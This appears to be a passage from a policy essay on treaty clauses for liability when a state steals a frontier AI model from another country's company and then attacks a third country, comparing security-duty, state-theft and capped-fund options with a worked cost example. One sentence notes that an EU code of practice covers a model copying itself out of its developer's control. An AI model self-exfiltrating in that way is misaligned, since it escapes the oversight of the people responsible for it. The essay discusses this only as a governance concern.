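To fill the gap, negotiators would have to decide how much A promises and who bears the remaining loss. The table shows what some possible clauses would do if B stole from a company in A and then attacked C.

| Clause | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A must ensure listed security measures | In the clear if it did so | None | Must find a missing measure |
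| A must prevent every theft | In breach even if it tried hard | None | Has to prove only the theft |
| A owes nothing when a state is the thief | Wants to prove that B did it | May be C's only target | Often left unpaid |
| A thief can't claim over its own theft | Protected from B's complaint | Loses that complaint | None |
| The company pays without fault, up to a cap | Less exposed if its company can pay | Can still be sued for the attack | Paid sooner, perhaps not in full |

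**Conduct or result.** No government with a frontier AI company is likely to guarantee that nobody will steal a model. A general promise of "appropriate" security would be easier to sign but would leave C arguing about what was appropriate. A list of measures, revised every year or so, would be more useful to both sides. The EU's AI Act offers a starting point because it already requires providers of the most capable models to protect them from theft. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the accompanying code of practice covers access controls, encryption, insider threats and simulated attacks, and that these protections apply until the company publishes or securely deletes the model. The code also covers a model that copies itself out of the company's control, which a treaty that mentioned only "theft" might miss.

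Independent auditors would then have something definite to check. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) consider audits of this general kind feasible for frontier development.

Exempting all thefts by foreign states would remove the treaty's protection where the danger is greatest. It would also reward A for blaming a foreign government whenever the evidence was unclear. A narrower exception would excuse A only if it proved that a state was responsible *and* that the company met the required level when the theft occurred. This would give A a reason to reach that level and keep the evidence.

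The wording of an AI treaty needs care. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion did not cover the attack, even though Western governments had blamed Russia's military. If the treaty copied the word "hostilities" from the nuclear and oil conventions, A and C could have the same dispute.

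**Claims by the thief.** A could already answer B's complaint with the *Chorzów* principle, but an express clause would spare A from proving that B's theft had kept A from doing its duty. The clause should cover only B's claims for compensation and leave other parties free to demand better security. It also needs a procedure for deciding who the thief was. The clause would be useless against a state that could veto that decision, as the United States and China could in MIRI's council.

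**Shared or capped liability.** A treaty could cap what the company pays and set up a fund to pay further compensation. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (UK government, 2025), which works roughly this way, the state where the installation stands ensures that a first amount is available. If that runs out, all the parties contribute public money, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. An AI treaty could base contributions on computing power instead, so that countries with large AI industries paid most.

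Suppose B's attack costs C $2 billion, the company's liability is capped at $500 million and the fund pays up to $1 billion. C would receive $1.5 billion without having to prove that A's neglect made a difference. If A had 60% of the parties' computing power and contributed in that proportion, it would pay $600 million of the fund's $1 billion. Under an all-or-nothing test of causation, A might have paid nothing. C could still try to recover the remaining $500 million from B.

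Liability without fault also gives the company a reason to make improvements that an all-or-nothing test ignores. If better security reduced the chance of theft from 60% to 50%, and every theft led to an attack that used up the cap, the saving per attempt would be:

(0.60 − 0.50) × $500 million = $50 million

Spending up to that amount would be worthwhile for the company. But A might become less vigilant if it expected the company and other governments to pay most of the bill. The fund could counter this by charging A more for each company below the required level.

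The parties would still have to settle whether a payment from the fund ended C's claim against A. C would want a clause like Article XVIII of the Vienna Convention, which preserves such claims. A would probably insist, as a condition of contributing, that payment end the claim. C might do well to accept, since its claim would be hard to prove and it could count on the payment.

B's signature would be the hardest to get. Mahmood argues that strategic arms agreements have worked only between equals, or when a weaker state decided it could not win the competition. A country whose AI companies are behind has more to gain from stealing models than from promising not to. It might change its mind once its own companies had models that others wanted to steal.
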